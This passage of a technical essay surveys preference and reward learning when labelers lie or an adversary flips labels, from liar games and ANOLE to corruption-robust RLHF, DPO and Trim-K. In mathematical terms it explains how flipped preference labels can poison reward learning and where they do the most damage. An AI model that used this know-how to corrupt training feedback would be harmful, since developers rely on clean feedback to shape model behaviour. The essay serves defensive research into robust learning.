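To reach one third, the robot confirms each stretch several times before halving it again. Most contradictions then cost three answers instead of four. Dhagat and colleagues prove that

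8·log n / (1 − 3r)²

questions are enough, which is 164 for the robot at a 10% share and 8,000 at 30%. This guarantee is looser than the one for the simpler strategy until the share is almost one quarter. A robot that expects 10% lies is therefore better off with the simpler strategy.

| Questions allowed | Batch, one lie | Adaptive, one lie | Batch, 10% lies | Adaptive, 10% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
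| Any subset of goals | 14 | 14 | About 36 | About 19 |
| One preference at a time | 30 | 21 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Cuts on a line | 3,069 | Between 14 and 21 | Impossible | At most 37 |

All the numbers are for 1,024 candidates. The figure of 21 for cuts comes from asking each binary search question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree.

Cuts also do well against a fixed number of lies, and the near-optimal strategies of Dagan and colleagues use only cuts. Cicalese and Rossi report that cuts cannot always achieve the exact minimum number of questions against even one lie, but that interval questions can. An example is "Is your ideal speed between 200 and 500?" For two lies, the questioner may have to ask about two intervals at once. For three, Cicalese and Rossi prove that four intervals per question are enough, but few people would want to answer such questions.

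*Robust and adaptive search* (Disser and Kratsch, 2018) gives a method that works without knowing the lie limit. The labeler replies "lower", "higher" or "that's the one". Before moving on, the questioner rechecks the last point where the search turned in the other direction, and takes a step back if the answer has changed. This takes at most 2·log n + 4k questions, or 32 for the robot with three lies. However, the method assumes that "that's the one" is never a lie, which may not be true of people.

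If the share of lies must stay within the limit at every point in the search, both bit questions and cuts work for any limit below one half, because Aslam and Dhagat's slow strategy for that game can use either kind.

### Two batches

For subset questions and a fixed number of lies, adapting once is almost as good as adapting after every answer. In *The Two-Batch Liar Game over an Arbitrary Channel*, Dumitriu and Spencer (2005) proved that as the number of questions grows, two batches can handle essentially as many candidates as a fully adaptive strategy. They had expected two batches to do significantly worse. It is still open whether one batch can do the same, though they lean mildly toward yes.

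Their first batch contains nearly all of the questions and asks for the digits of the goal. The second has only about k·log q questions, which find and correct the lies. If the robot allows for two lies, 56 goals are still possible after its ten ordinary questions: one that fits every answer, ten that contradict one answer, and 45 that contradict two. The robot then writes eight more questions and sends them together. Eight answers can form 256 different records, and the robot must choose the questions so that no two goals can produce the same record.

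By Berlekamp's count, the goal that fits everything needs 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 records, each of the next ten needs nine, and each of the other 45 needs one. The total is 172, so there is enough room. To prevent overlaps, the robot can choose questions whose true answers are all "no" for the first goal and exactly four "yes" for each of the next ten. It also makes sure that any two of those ten goals differ on at least four answers. The other 45 goals can then use any leftover records. The robot has asked 18 questions in two batches, and a fully adaptive questioner would also need at least 18.

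The two-batch scheme suits human labelers fairly well, because each question in the long first batch is about one preference. With 100 preferences and three lies, the minimum is 119 questions, so a two-batch scheme that reached it would have only 19 difficult questions, though these would still be about arbitrary sets of goals.

### Preference data collected in one pass

In a batch, the developer chooses all the comparisons before seeing any labels. Mazumdar and Pal note that this is often the practical choice in crowdsourcing, because workers can be slow to reply and a batch lets many of them work at once. But a batch can require many more questions, even when the questions are simple and nobody lies. To sort n items into g groups by asking whether two items belong together, an adaptive questioner, who can use earlier answers to choose the next question, needs about n·g questions, while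 a batch needs a number proportional to n² when there are three or more groups.

A second pass can recover much of what a single pass loses. To find the ideal speed despite one lie, the robot could first ask about 31 evenly spaced cuts, three times each, to learn which stretch of 32 settings contains the target. It could then do the same with the 31 cuts inside that stretch, for a total of 186 questions instead of 3,069. For the ten either-or preferences, it could ask about each one twice, then a third time if the answers conflict. This needs at most 21 questions, as few as any adaptive strategy that asks about one preference at a time. A developer could likewise collect two labels for every comparison and a third when the two labels disagree.

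One extra pass helps less when a fixed share of the answers may be lies. If that share is 10%, two passes of equal length can separate nine ordered candidates, compared with five for one pass. A method that handles 1,024 candidates has to revise its questions many more times.

These limits for batches apply to goals on a line, where only one cut separates two neighbors. Comparisons between options that differ in many features can divide the goals in more ways. Suppose the robot's reward adds up ten equally important preferences, and the two options in each comparison differ on all ten by normally distributed random amounts. Reversing one preference then changes the true answer to about 20.5% of the comparisons, so in a large enough batch the robot can tolerate just over 10% lies, twice the limit for asking about one preference at a time. However, the owner has to weigh ten considerations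 at once, and the options are often almost equally good, so honest mistakes may use up some of that extra tolerance.

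## What happened when liar-game methods were applied to preferences?

Berlekamp's volume and the weighted search work with comparisons as well as subset questions, so a questioner can compute either one to choose the best comparison from any list. Researchers have used this approach to adapt robots to their users, learn rankings and sort items into groups.

### Choosing comparisons by volume

Ren and colleagues designed ANOLE for a robot that has practised many related tasks, such as running at different speeds, and must find out which one a new user wants. The robot receives rewards during practice, but with the new user it gets only the answers to a few comparisons.

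Each candidate goal is a *task embedding*, a list of five numbers that the robot's policy takes as an extra input. Changing the numbers changes the behavior, so once the robot has the right embedding it can do the task without more training. The network that predicts users' preferences takes the same five numbers. It scores each moment of two trajectories, adds up the scores and applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the totals. The search then has five steps:

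1. Draw a pool of candidate embeddings close to those of the practice tasks, where the policy is reliable.
2. Draw 100 random pairs of recorded trajectories. For each pair, compute the volume that would remain after either answer.
3. Show the user the pair whose larger remaining volume is smallest.
4. Add one contradiction to every candidate for which the network predicted the other answer.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the questions run out, then use the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

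Suppose there are 18 candidates, ten questions and at most two lies. A first comparison that splits the candidates nine and nine leaves a volume of 504 after either answer. A ten-eight split leaves 540 or 468, depending on the answer, so ANOLE would choose the even split. ANOLE's last step always produces a goal, even if several candidates, or none, are still within the lie budget.

### Tests with simulated and human labelers

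Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated control tasks. The robots had to run forward or backward, at a certain speed, in a certain direction, or to a certain place. A program acted as the labeler, comparing the true rewards of two trajectories and reversing each answer with 20% probability. ANOLE had ten comparisons and a lie budget of two.

They compared it with four other methods. Greedy binary search used the same candidates and the same network, but chose questions that would halve the set of candidates that no answer had contradicted. Another asked about random pairs. The other two were versions of PEARL, an earlier system in which a neural network estimates the embedding directly from the comparisons. One of these was trained on comparisons with 20% of the labels flipped.

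ANOLE did clearly better than the others. Choosing questions at random also beat both versions of PEARL, so keeping a list of candidates and counting contradictions helped even without using the volume to choose questions. When the labeler made no errors, greedy search did as well as ANOLE. Ren and colleagues tried flip rates of 10% and 30%, and ANOLE's advantage grew with the rate. Errors hurt ANOLE, but much less than they hurt greedy search.

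When the simulated labeler followed the Bradley–Terry model, random questions did about as well as ANOLE. Most pairs of trajectories were easy to tell apart, so this labeler was almost always right. The volume therefore helped only when the labeler also made mistakes on easy comparisons.

ANOLE was also tested with human labelers, who gave 600 answers over 20 runs on each of three tasks. About 6.2% of the answers were wrong, and the robots did better than with the 20% flips. This test is weaker evidence than the simulations because two of the three tasks had only two possible goals, forward and backward, and Ren and colleagues did not run the other methods with human answers. They also told the participants which goal to pursue, so the errors were mistakes in judging a display. People answering about their own preferences may make more errors, or different ones.

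### What ANOLE guarantees

The liar-game method is guaranteed to succeed against two lies, wherever they occur. Ren and colleagues tested random flips instead because they consider independent errors a more realistic model of unintended mistakes. At a 20% error rate, however, ten answers contain three or more errors in 32% of runs, and the guarantee does not cover those runs. The tests do show that ANOLE's performance degrades gradually when errors exceed the two-lie limit, which the theory does not guarantee.

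One extra test came closer to chosen lies by having the labeler answer the first two questions falsely and the rest truthfully. This used the full budget of two lies on the questions that are usually the most informative. Ren and colleagues plot the results but do not discuss them. An adversary who could see each comparison before deciding whether to lie might do more damage.

ANOLE can fail with as few as two lies because of how it sets the size of its candidate pool. With two lies allowed in ten answers, each candidate accounts for 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 possible records. ANOLE uses 18 candidates, the most the volume bound permits, but meeting the bound does not guarantee that a successful strategy exists. After the first answer, the candidates must account for no more than 512 records in total for success to remain certain, and a split of ten and eight can leave 540. The guarantee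 is therefore lost at the first question if none of the 100 sampled pairs divides the pool evenly. The prediction network can also be wrong about the true goal, and each such mistake counts toward the two-lie limit.

Under random errors, some failures are unavoidable. Ten answers with a 20% error rate carry at most 10 × (1 − H(0.2)) = 2.8 bits of information, while identifying one of 18 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 18 = 4.2 bits. By Fano's inequality, which converts this shortfall into a minimum failure rate, any method picks the wrong candidate in at least 17% of runs. Picking a neighboring candidate may do little harm, since it produces similar behavior.

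The experiments also leave out an obvious competitor, a method that assumes random errors and chooses the comparison with the highest expected information. It could use the same pool and network as ANOLE. Its last step would also be the same, because if every answer has the same chance of being wrong, the candidate with the fewest contradictions is also the most likely one. The tests show that allowing for errors beats ignoring them, but they don't show that choosing comparisons by volume beats a good random-noise method.

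### Correcting a ranking

*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe, 2017) uses a different kind of question, in which the system shows the user a complete ranking, such as a list of search results, and the user either accepts it or points out two neighboring items in the wrong order.

The system could swap the two items and show the list again, but with ten items that can take 45 corrections, one for each pair. A correction also gives information about rankings the user has not seen. If the user's first reply is that the fifth item belongs above the fourth, it contradicts every ranking that puts them the other way round, which is half of all rankings. The system can use this information to search among the possible rankings.

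Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe search the network of rankings in which neighbors differ by one swap of adjacent items. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. A truthful correction fixes exactly one pair, so it always leads one step closer to the user's ranking. The weighted search requires this property. With it, the system can always show a ranking for which any correction contradicts at least half of the remaining candidates. Ten items have 10! = 3,628,800 rankings, and 21 truthful replies are enough to find the right one.

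In Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe's error model, each reply is wrong independently with a known probability below one half, and an adversary chooses what the wrong replies are. Dereniowski and colleagues also let the adversary choose which replies to falsify, up to a share r. For ten items, their bound of log n / (1 − H(r)), where n is now the number of rankings, is about 41 replies when r is 10%, 78 when it is 20%, and 184 when it is 30%.

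In the worst case, a correction is hardly more useful than a yes-or-no answer, even though a user looking at ten items has ten possible replies. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove that a truthful user who always points out the least informative mistake can make any method need a number of replies proportional to m·log m for m items, which is the same order as sorting by pairwise comparisons.

The method also works with clicks. If someone skips three search results and clicks on the fourth, the system infers that the fourth belongs above the other three. But the method fails if the user may point out any two items in the wrong order, however far apart. Suppose the candidates are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and the system shows ABCD. The reply "D belongs above A" fits the other three candidates, so it eliminates only one. With ten items and ten rankings formed the same way, a reply may eliminate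 only one of them. Another method handles such replies efficiently if they are all true, but Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe leave open how to fit it into their framework. *The Complexity of Interactively Learning a Stable Matching by Trial and Error* (2020) shows that the framework also fails for one method of learning stable matchings. A stable matching pairs up two groups so that no two people would both rather be with each other than with their partners.

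Computing which ranking to show is a separate difficulty. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings, far too many to weigh individually, although the bound is only about 115 replies when 10% of them are lies. If all the replies are true, the system can draw random rankings that fit them and estimate the best one to show. False replies can create a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, which no ranking fits. Emamjomeh-Zadeh and Kempe prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that drawing suitable random rankings is intractable in one extreme case. They leave the question open for ordinary error rates.

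They also point out that people may overlook a mistake far down a list. A user who stops reading after the fifth result and accepts the ranking has given a false reply if there is a mistake further down, and this is probably more common than a false correction. Their model, however, gives every reply the same chance of being wrong.

### Sorting items into groups

Suppose a robot must put 60 household items on four shelves the way its owner likes, and can only ask whether two items belong on the same shelf. With n items, g shelves and a truthful owner, the best strategy needs up to n(g − 1) − g(g − 1)/2 questions, or 174 here. If the robot does not know how many shelves the owner has in mind, it needs up to 230.

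In 2024, DePavia, Medrano Martín del Campo and Tani, in *Optimal Algorithms for Learning Partitions with Faulty Oracles*, worked out what happens when up to k answers are false. (They write the lie budget as ℓ.) Lies add a number of questions proportional to

(n − g)k + g²k,

and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. For the shelves, the formula gives 56 + 16 = 72 questions per lie, before the constant, which they describe as small. Repeating each of the 174 questions until k + 1 answers agree would add 175 per lie.

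The two terms come from different kinds of lies. A false "yes" puts together two items that belong apart, and guarding against it takes about n − g questions per lie. A false "no" separates two items that belong together, and guarding against it takes about g² questions per lie. The terms differ because the robot has to confirm a different number of answers in each case. To show which items share a shelf, it needs a chain of "yes" answers through each group, which takes 56 answers for 60 items on four shelves. To show that the four shelves are different, it needs a "no" for each pair of shelves, using one item from each shelf, which takes six answers.

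The algorithm for a known number of shelves starts with every item in its own group and builds a set of items that seem to belong on different shelves. It compares each new item with those already in the set. If "no" answers outnumber "yes" answers for a pair, the algorithm treats the two items as belonging on different shelves for now and moves on. If "yes" answers lead by more than the allowed number of false answers, the items must belong together, and the algorithm merges their groups. When the set reaches five items, at least one "no" must have been false, because there are only four shelves, so the algorithm discards the set and starts a new one.

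DePavia and colleagues suggest treating the lie budget as a security parameter. In their example, a competitor has planted a few hostile workers in a crowd, and the questioner asks a new person each time. Since each worker answers only once, the number of false answers cannot exceed the number of hostile workers. The questioner sets the budget by guessing how many hostile workers the competitor can afford.

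The guess is much less useful if the competitor controls a fixed share of the answers. As when the robot asks about one preference at a time, it needs more than k questions about each item. Each question covers two items, so sorting 60 items takes more than 30k questions. One lie in every 30 answers (3.3%) is therefore too many, as is a share of 2/n for n items.

All of this assumes that a repeated question can get a different answer. According to DePavia and colleagues, even a few persistent errors make exact recovery impossible. Suppose the owner wants the cup and the bowl on one shelf and the plate on another, and the alternative is the cup alone and the bowl with the plate. Only two questions distinguish these arrangements: whether the bowl goes with the cup, and whether it goes with the plate. If the owner says "no" to both, one answer is false, and asking again does not reveal which.

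However, the impossibility depends on small groups. If the robot knows there are exactly two shelves, any two possible arrangements of 60 items differ on at least 59 of the 1,770 pairs. Asking about every pair once would then identify the correct arrangement despite up to 29 false answers, persistent or not.

### When the true goal is not among the candidates

Each of these methods assumes that one of its candidates is right. ANOLE's pool is a sample from a continuous range, so it almost never contains the user's exact goal. If the goals are directions and the pool holds 18 of them, drawn uniformly at random, the widest gap between neighbors averages about 70 degrees. A user in the middle of that gap is 35 degrees from the nearest candidate, which predicts the wrong answer on about 35/180 = 19% of random comparisons. That is about two answers in ten, so a user who makes no mistakes may still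 use up the two lies the method allows. A larger pool would narrow the gaps, but ten questions cannot guarantee finding the right candidate among more than 18 when two answers may be lies.

A questioner can seldom tell from the answers that the true goal is missing from the candidates. With 16 candidates, ten subset questions can guarantee success against up to two lies. Each candidate then has 56 possible records of answers that, allowing for two lies, fit it and no other candidate. Together these make up 896 of the 1,024 possible records, so someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have an 87.5% chance of seeming to have one of the 16 goals. To detect such cases, the questioner has to ask more questions than the minimum or use fewer candidates.

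For rankings, the candidates include every possible order, so the assumption holds for anyone who has a complete order in mind. Drago, Mussi and Metelli observe that people often find two options incomparable and that existing work overlooks this. A ranking system would count one of the two possible replies about such a pair as a lie, although neither is wrong. Groupings have a similar problem. An owner might want the mug near the kettle and the kettle near the toaster, but not the mug near the toaster. No arrangement of shelves fits all three answers, even though each is sincere.

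### Choosing the lie budget

The questioner usually has to set the lie budget before asking any questions. The table shows the trade-off for ten answers with independent errors, using the error rates from Ren and colleagues' simulations and from their human labelers.

| Lies allowed | Most candidates possible | Runs over budget at 20% errors | Runs over budget at 6.2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 89% | 47% |
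| 1 | 93 | 62% | 12% |
| 2 | 18 | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 5 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 3% | Under 0.1% |

At the human error rate, a budget of two lies is sensible. At a 20% error rate, no budget works well, because one that covers nearly all runs lets the questioner distinguish only two candidates. The questioner would do better to ask more questions.

Ren and colleagues could measure the 6.2% only because they had assigned the goals. With a person's real preferences, nobody else knows the correct answers. Repeating some questions gives an estimate of the error rate if the errors are random, but a hostile labeler can answer the repeats consistently and lie elsewhere. Underestimating the error rate is risky. A ranking system that plans for 10% lies stops after 41 replies and tolerates four false ones, but a user who errs 20% of the time gives about eight false replies in 41. Planning for 20% nearly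 doubles the number of replies needed.

When the robot knows that there are four shelves, the algorithm by DePavia and colleagues needs no limit on false "no" answers, because it can detect them when the answers put five items on five different shelves. It asks more questions only when such lies occur. It still needs a limit on false "yes" answers, and whether any algorithm can avoid that is an open question. If the robot doesn't know the number of shelves, it needs both limits to be sure of the result.

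Xu and Zhu (2025) later addressed ANOLE's problem in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding*, assuming a limit ε on the labeler's error instead of a lie budget. They train the embeddings so that a user prefers the behavior whose embedding is more similar to that of the user's goal. Each question compares the behaviors of two candidates, chosen to divide the remaining candidates as evenly as possible. If ε is zero, the system's estimate converges to the true goal. Otherwise, they prove only that the true goal keeps a minimum probability density, which shrinks as ε grows and reaches zero at ε = ½. Their proof still requires the new user's goal to come from the same distribution as the practice tasks. On simulated robots, they report substantial improvements over their baselines.

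## How many adversarial flips can reward learning tolerate?

Liar-game methods choose one goal from a list, but developers usually fit a reward with adjustable weights. A *linear reward* scores an option by multiplying each of its d features by a weight and adding the results, so a goal is a list of d weights. Comparisons cannot determine these weights exactly, but a close estimate is usually enough to act well. Researchers therefore ask how much value the learner loses to flips. A fixed number of flips causes a limited total loss, however long learning continues. When flips make up a fixed share of the answers, some loss remains however much data the learner collects.

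### Contextual search

Suppose the household robot could do a different job each evening, and each job has its own mix of features, such as noise and duration. The robot asks its owner, "Is this job worth more to you than 20 minutes of quiet?" It can choose the number of minutes but not the job. It makes a mistake whenever its number differs from the job's true value by at least a tolerance η. Computer scientists call this problem *contextual search*. A shop faces the same problem when it sets a price for each product and sees only whether the customer buys.

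With one feature, a single lie can ruin a binary search, but the robot can protect itself by repeating each question. *Contextual Search in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (2020) points out that the robot cannot repeat questions when there are several features, because the features change from one job to the next.

Paes Leme, Podimata and Schneider (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Contextual Search through Density Updates*, give a method that never rules out any candidate. It spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible goals and then repeats three steps:

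1. For the new job, pick a number such that equal weight lies clearly above and clearly below it. "Clearly" means by at least η/2.
2. Ask whether the job's value is above or below that number.
3. Multiply the weight of goals clearly on the side of the answer by 3/2, and of goals clearly on the other side by 1/2. Leave the rest unchanged.

The weighted search by Dereniowski and colleagues is similar, and its constant Γ corresponds to the ratio of 3 between the two factors.

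To bound the number of mistakes, consider the weight on goals within η/2 of the true one. A lie can at most halve it. If the robot makes a costly mistake and the owner answers truthfully, all of these goals are clearly on the correct side, so their weight grows by a factor of 3/2. No other truthful answer reduces it. Since it starts at about (η/2)^d and can never exceed 1, the number L of costly mistakes with truthful answers satisfies

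L ≤ 1.71 × (C + d·log(2/η)),

with the logarithm to base 2. The robot may also make a costly mistake in each round with a lie, so one lie adds at most 2.71 mistakes. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.01, the robot makes at most about 131 costly mistakes if the owner is truthful, and 100 lies add at most 271.

No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because finding the goal takes a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/η) even without lies, and an adversary can make the first C answers useless. The bound for an earlier method by Krishnamurthy and colleagues multiplies C by log T·log(1/η), where T is the number of rounds.

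The method does not require C as an input. With one feature, its bound is proportional to C + log n, where n plays the role of 1/η, while the formula by Rivest and colleagues for the liar game is log n + k·log log n plus a smaller term. Paes Leme and colleagues explain that the results do not conflict, because Rivest and colleagues count every question and assume a fixed number of lies and a very large n, whereas contextual search counts only mistakes that incur a loss. A liar-game questioner stops once a single candidate remains, but the robot never learns that it has finished, because it cannot tell which answers were lies or whether its current estimate is good.

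Tracking the weights is difficult in practice because T questions can cut the space of goals into about T^d pieces, each with its own weight. A second method in the same paper avoids this by keeping the weights smooth and basing its number on their average. It runs in polynomial time, and its total error is at most proportional to C₁ + d·log T, where C₁ adds up the sizes of the distortions instead of counting them. Slight misjudgments by an honest owner therefore do little harm. If an owner misjudges each of T jobs by 1/T, all T answers count as corrupted, but C₁ is only 1.

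### Dueling bandits

Contextual search assumes that every answer the adversary does not flip is correct. The *dueling bandit* problem also allows random errors. In each round the learner picks two options, and the labeler chooses between them with a probability that depends on their reward difference, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The regret of a round is the best option's reward minus the first option's reward, plus the same difference for the second.

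In the version by Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, an adversary sees the chosen pair and the true answer before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip up to C of the T answers. Apart from constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is at most

d√T/κ + dC/κ.

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which is present even if nobody lies. The second is the regret added by the flips. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. Di and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has regret at least proportional to (d√T + dC)/κ on some problem of this type. Their upper bound is therefore nearly the best possible if the curve can have any shape.

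Each flip adds about d times as much regret here as in contextual search, because a learner that wrongly dismisses an option stops choosing it and gets no more answers about it. To be safe, the learner has to test each of the d features often enough that C flips could not have hidden a good option, even though the adversary has only C flips in total. In contextual search, a high-regret mistake always produces an answer that helps correct it unless the adversary lies again, so the extra regret comes only from lies that actually occur.

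If the adversary can flip a share r of the answers, C equals rT and the average loss per round is about dr/κ, which does not shrink over time. The lower bound means no learner can avoid this loss in the worst case, so the share a learner can tolerate falls as the number of features grows. The robot that asks about one preference at a time has the same problem.

The slope κ can matter even more than d. On the logistic curve, 1/κ is about 10 if reward differences never exceed 2, and about 150 if they can reach 5. A second algorithm by Di and colleagues, designed for the logistic curve, removes 1/κ from the term that grows with √T. This is possible because a successful learner mostly compares good options with similar rewards, where the curve is steep. The factor stays in the term for flips because an adversary can save its flips for clear-cut comparisons, where, as before, one flip can outweigh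 many correct labels.

An adversary is less dangerous if it must choose its flips before seeing which pair the learner picks. Di and colleagues cite a method by Saha and Gaillard for a fixed list of options, where each such flip adds only a constant to the regret.

### Uncertainty weighting

The algorithm limits the damage from each flip by giving less weight to comparisons in directions it has rarely explored. If the robot has seen hundreds of comparisons about noise but only two about speed, a false answer about noise hardly changes the estimate, while one about speed can change it completely.

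Let φ be the difference between the two options' features. The learner keeps a matrix Σ that adds up the directions of its earlier comparisons, and computes

u = √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

which is large when few earlier comparisons pointed in the direction of φ. The new comparison then gets a weight of

w = min(1, γ/u),

where γ is a cap chosen in advance. A flip can shift the estimate by at most w·u, measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, and the weight keeps this at or below γ. All C flips together can therefore shift it by at most γC. Di and colleagues set γ to √d/(C√κ), which makes this total about as large as the sampling error the learner has to allow for anyway.

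With this choice, a comparison between options that differ by one unit gets full weight once the learner has evidence equivalent to about C²/d comparisons in that direction. For ten features (d = 10) and 20 flips (C = 20), that is 40 comparisons. If the learner has evidence equivalent to only ten, the next comparison gets half weight. Honest answers about unfamiliar features also get less weight, so the learner explores those features more slowly.

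The benefit is largest over long periods. For the related problem in which the learner sees numerical rewards, Di and colleagues list an earlier bound of dC√T and a later one, obtained with similar weights, of d√T + dC. Over 10,000 rounds, each flip adds 100 times as much to the earlier bound as to the later one.

Setting the cap requires an upper limit on C. If the limit is higher than the actual number of flips, it replaces C in the regret bound. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the regret may grow in proportion to T. A limit of about √T does not change the order of the regret, since the second term in the bound is then no larger than the first. This allows for about 100 flips in 10,000 rounds (1%), but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). According to Di and colleagues, earlier work proved that an algorithm that is near-optimal on clean answers cannot also keep its average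 loss shrinking when the number of flips exceeds the order of √T.

### When rare bad outcomes matter most

Average reward can hide rare disasters, so some developers instead optimize the average over the worst cases. This is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). At a level α of 0.2, it is the average result in the worst 20% of cases. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use uncertainty weighting for this objective. After each of T attempts at a task, a labeler compares the result with one fixed reference, and an adversary can flip up to C of these labels. The main terms of the regret bound are

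(d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα).

At α = 0.2, the sampling term is √5 ≈ 2.2 times as large as for average reward, while each flip adds five times as much to the bound. CVaR gives the worst cases up to 1/α times their usual weight. Random errors fall on all cases, and the weights still average 1, so the sampling term grows by less than 1/α. An adversary can put its flips where the weight is highest, so their effect grows by the full factor of 1/α. If the learner must also learn how its actions affect the world, the bound gains a third term, which does not depend on C.

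Ni and Lai tested the weighted method on a small simulated task with two reward features, 6,000 attempts and 20 flips. Its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700 under four types of attack. A version that gave every comparison full weight and allowed for flips by being more cautious overall averaged between 5,367 and 5,505. The weighted method did better in every trial.

A third version ignored the possibility of flips and sometimes had lower regret than either of these because it explored less. However, the true reward stayed within its range of plausible rewards for the whole trial in only 80% of trials with 60 flips, and in none with 80 flips. Both cautious versions kept the true reward in range in every trial. A learner that ignores attacks may therefore perform better for a while even though it has ruled out the true reward.

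### Fixed datasets

Most preference training uses a dataset the developer has already collected, so the learner cannot collect more labels in directions where its estimate is uncertain. Researchers usually assume an adversary has inspected the data and changed a fraction ε of it. They then bound the *suboptimality gap*, the difference in value between a good target policy and the learned one.

More data cannot remove all of the error that adversarial flips cause. Suppose the true reward difference between two kinds of answer is 1, so honest labelers prefer the better kind 73% of the time. If an adversary flips 5% of all labels to favor the better kind, that rate rises to 78%, the same as if labelers were honest and the difference were 1.27. With a larger dataset and the same share of flipped labels, the learner only becomes more certain that the difference is 1.27.

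*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* states most of its bounds for datasets large enough that the error from corruption dominates. The full error is roughly a term that depends on ε plus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. Only the second term shrinks with more data. If the first term were equal to ε, the second would fall below it after about 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring constants, or 10,000 at 1% corruption (ε = 0.01).

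The first term depends on the data's *coverage*, meaning how well its comparisons represent the directions that matter. The paper's method fits the reward to the comparisons that agree best with it, then builds a set of plausible rewards. Under the weaker coverage assumptions, it picks a policy that does well even if the least favorable of these rewards is the true one. The table omits constants, which can be large.

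| Coverage assumption | How the gap grows with ε | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every direction | ε·exp(√ln(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Comparisons cover the directions that distinguish the target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| The same, and the data also cover the target's average features well | √ε | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The paper describes the first rate as almost proportional to ε, but at 1% corruption it is barely better than √ε. Its advantage becomes clear only when corruption is rarer.

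*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies numerical rewards, finds a gap proportional to ε/ξ that no method can remove even with infinite data. Here ε is the fraction of corrupted data, and ξ measures how much the data vary in the direction they cover worst. The bound is informative only if ε is at most ξ. When feature vectors have d entries and length at most 1, ξ cannot exceed 1/d, because a total variation of at most 1 is spread across d directions. With 100 features, the bound is uninformative when more than 1% of the data are corrupted, even if the data are spread evenly. Dueling bandits have the same dependence on d.

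Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyze RLHF and DPO together. With a linear reward, or the corresponding kind of policy for DPO, both reduce to logistic regression on feature differences. The error in the estimated weights then bounds the loss, which in the simplest case is at most twice the distance between the estimated and true weights. For DPO with randomly flipped labels, they prove an error bound proportional to 1/√N, while the earlier bound by Chowdhury and colleagues shrinks only as 1/N^(1/4). Halving the error bound takes four times as much data at the faster rate and 16 times as much at the slower one.

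They also wrote that the results in the 2024 version of the corruption paper were either too loose or had gaps in their proofs. The rates in the table come from that paper's July 2026 version.

Zhou and colleagues find that noise added to protect labelers' privacy can make an attack worse. A system may add this noise by reversing each label at random with a known probability, then correct for it during training. With a probability of 30%, the correction multiplies the influence of each recorded label by 1/(1 − 2 × 0.3) = 2.5. The random reversals cancel this factor on average for a flip made before the privacy step, but a flip made afterward gets all of it. Their theory and an experiment with GPT-2 both show that corruption after the privacy step is harder to handle.

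When several agents have their own rewards, the aim is an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behavior alone. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose gap from equilibrium is almost proportional to ε when the data cover every direction. A second method needs data covering only an equilibrium and each agent's departures from it, but its gap is proportional to √ε. Both gaps also grow with the number of agents. These two methods take too long to run in general, but a third achieves a gap proportional to √ε in much less time by using a weaker kind of equilibrium.

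### Removing the most influential comparisons

Trim-K Robust-DPO, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, removes the K comparisons whose reversal could do the most damage, without trying to find the flipped labels. K is the largest number of flips the developer expects.

The method can identify these comparisons before training because, in the linear form of DPO, flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed amount. Let v be the feature difference between the chosen and the rejected answer. The recorded label moves the model along v with weight 1 − σ(z), where z measures how strongly the model already favors the labeled choice. A flipped label moves it in the opposite direction with weight σ(z). The two weights sum to 1, so a flip always shifts the gradient by βv, where β is DPO's usual constant. The length of this shift depends on neither the model's current state nor the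 direction of the recorded label, so each comparison has a fixed impact score of β‖v‖.

Trim-K ranks the comparisons by impact score, drops the top K and trains on the rest. The main theorem bounds how far the resulting gradient can be from the gradient on the full, clean data:

(bias from removing good comparisons) + K·δ/(N − K),

where δ is the highest impact score among the comparisons that remain. The second term is the worst that K flips can do after trimming. The first is present even without an attack, and is at most (K·δ + S)/N, where S is the sum of the K removed scores.

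Suppose ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 2, the rest have a score of 0.5, and the adversary can flip ten. In plain DPO, the flips can shift the gradient by up to 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.020. After trimming, they can shift it by only 10 × 0.5/990 = 0.005, but trimming can also add a bias of up to (5 + 20)/1,000 = 0.025. The bound on the total is therefore 0.030, worse than plain DPO's 0.020. Trimming is always worse by this measure when the bias reaches its bound, because that bound already includes S/N, the most that K flips can shift the gradient in plain DPO. The actual bias may be much smaller, and it is zero if the remaining comparisons have the same average gradient as the full dataset. Whether trimming helps depends on the data and the attack, and Yang and colleagues say their theorem does not rank the methods.

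Dividing the gradient error by the curvature of the training loss bounds the error in the fitted weights. This curvature is small when labelers nearly always agree or when some directions have little data. The same two conditions make flips more harmful through κ and ξ. A penalty for moving far from the starting model increases the curvature but adds its own bias.

Soft-Trim-K keeps all the comparisons but gives the K most influential ones progressively less weight, with the most influential counting least. It loses less information than Trim-K when the expected attack does not happen.

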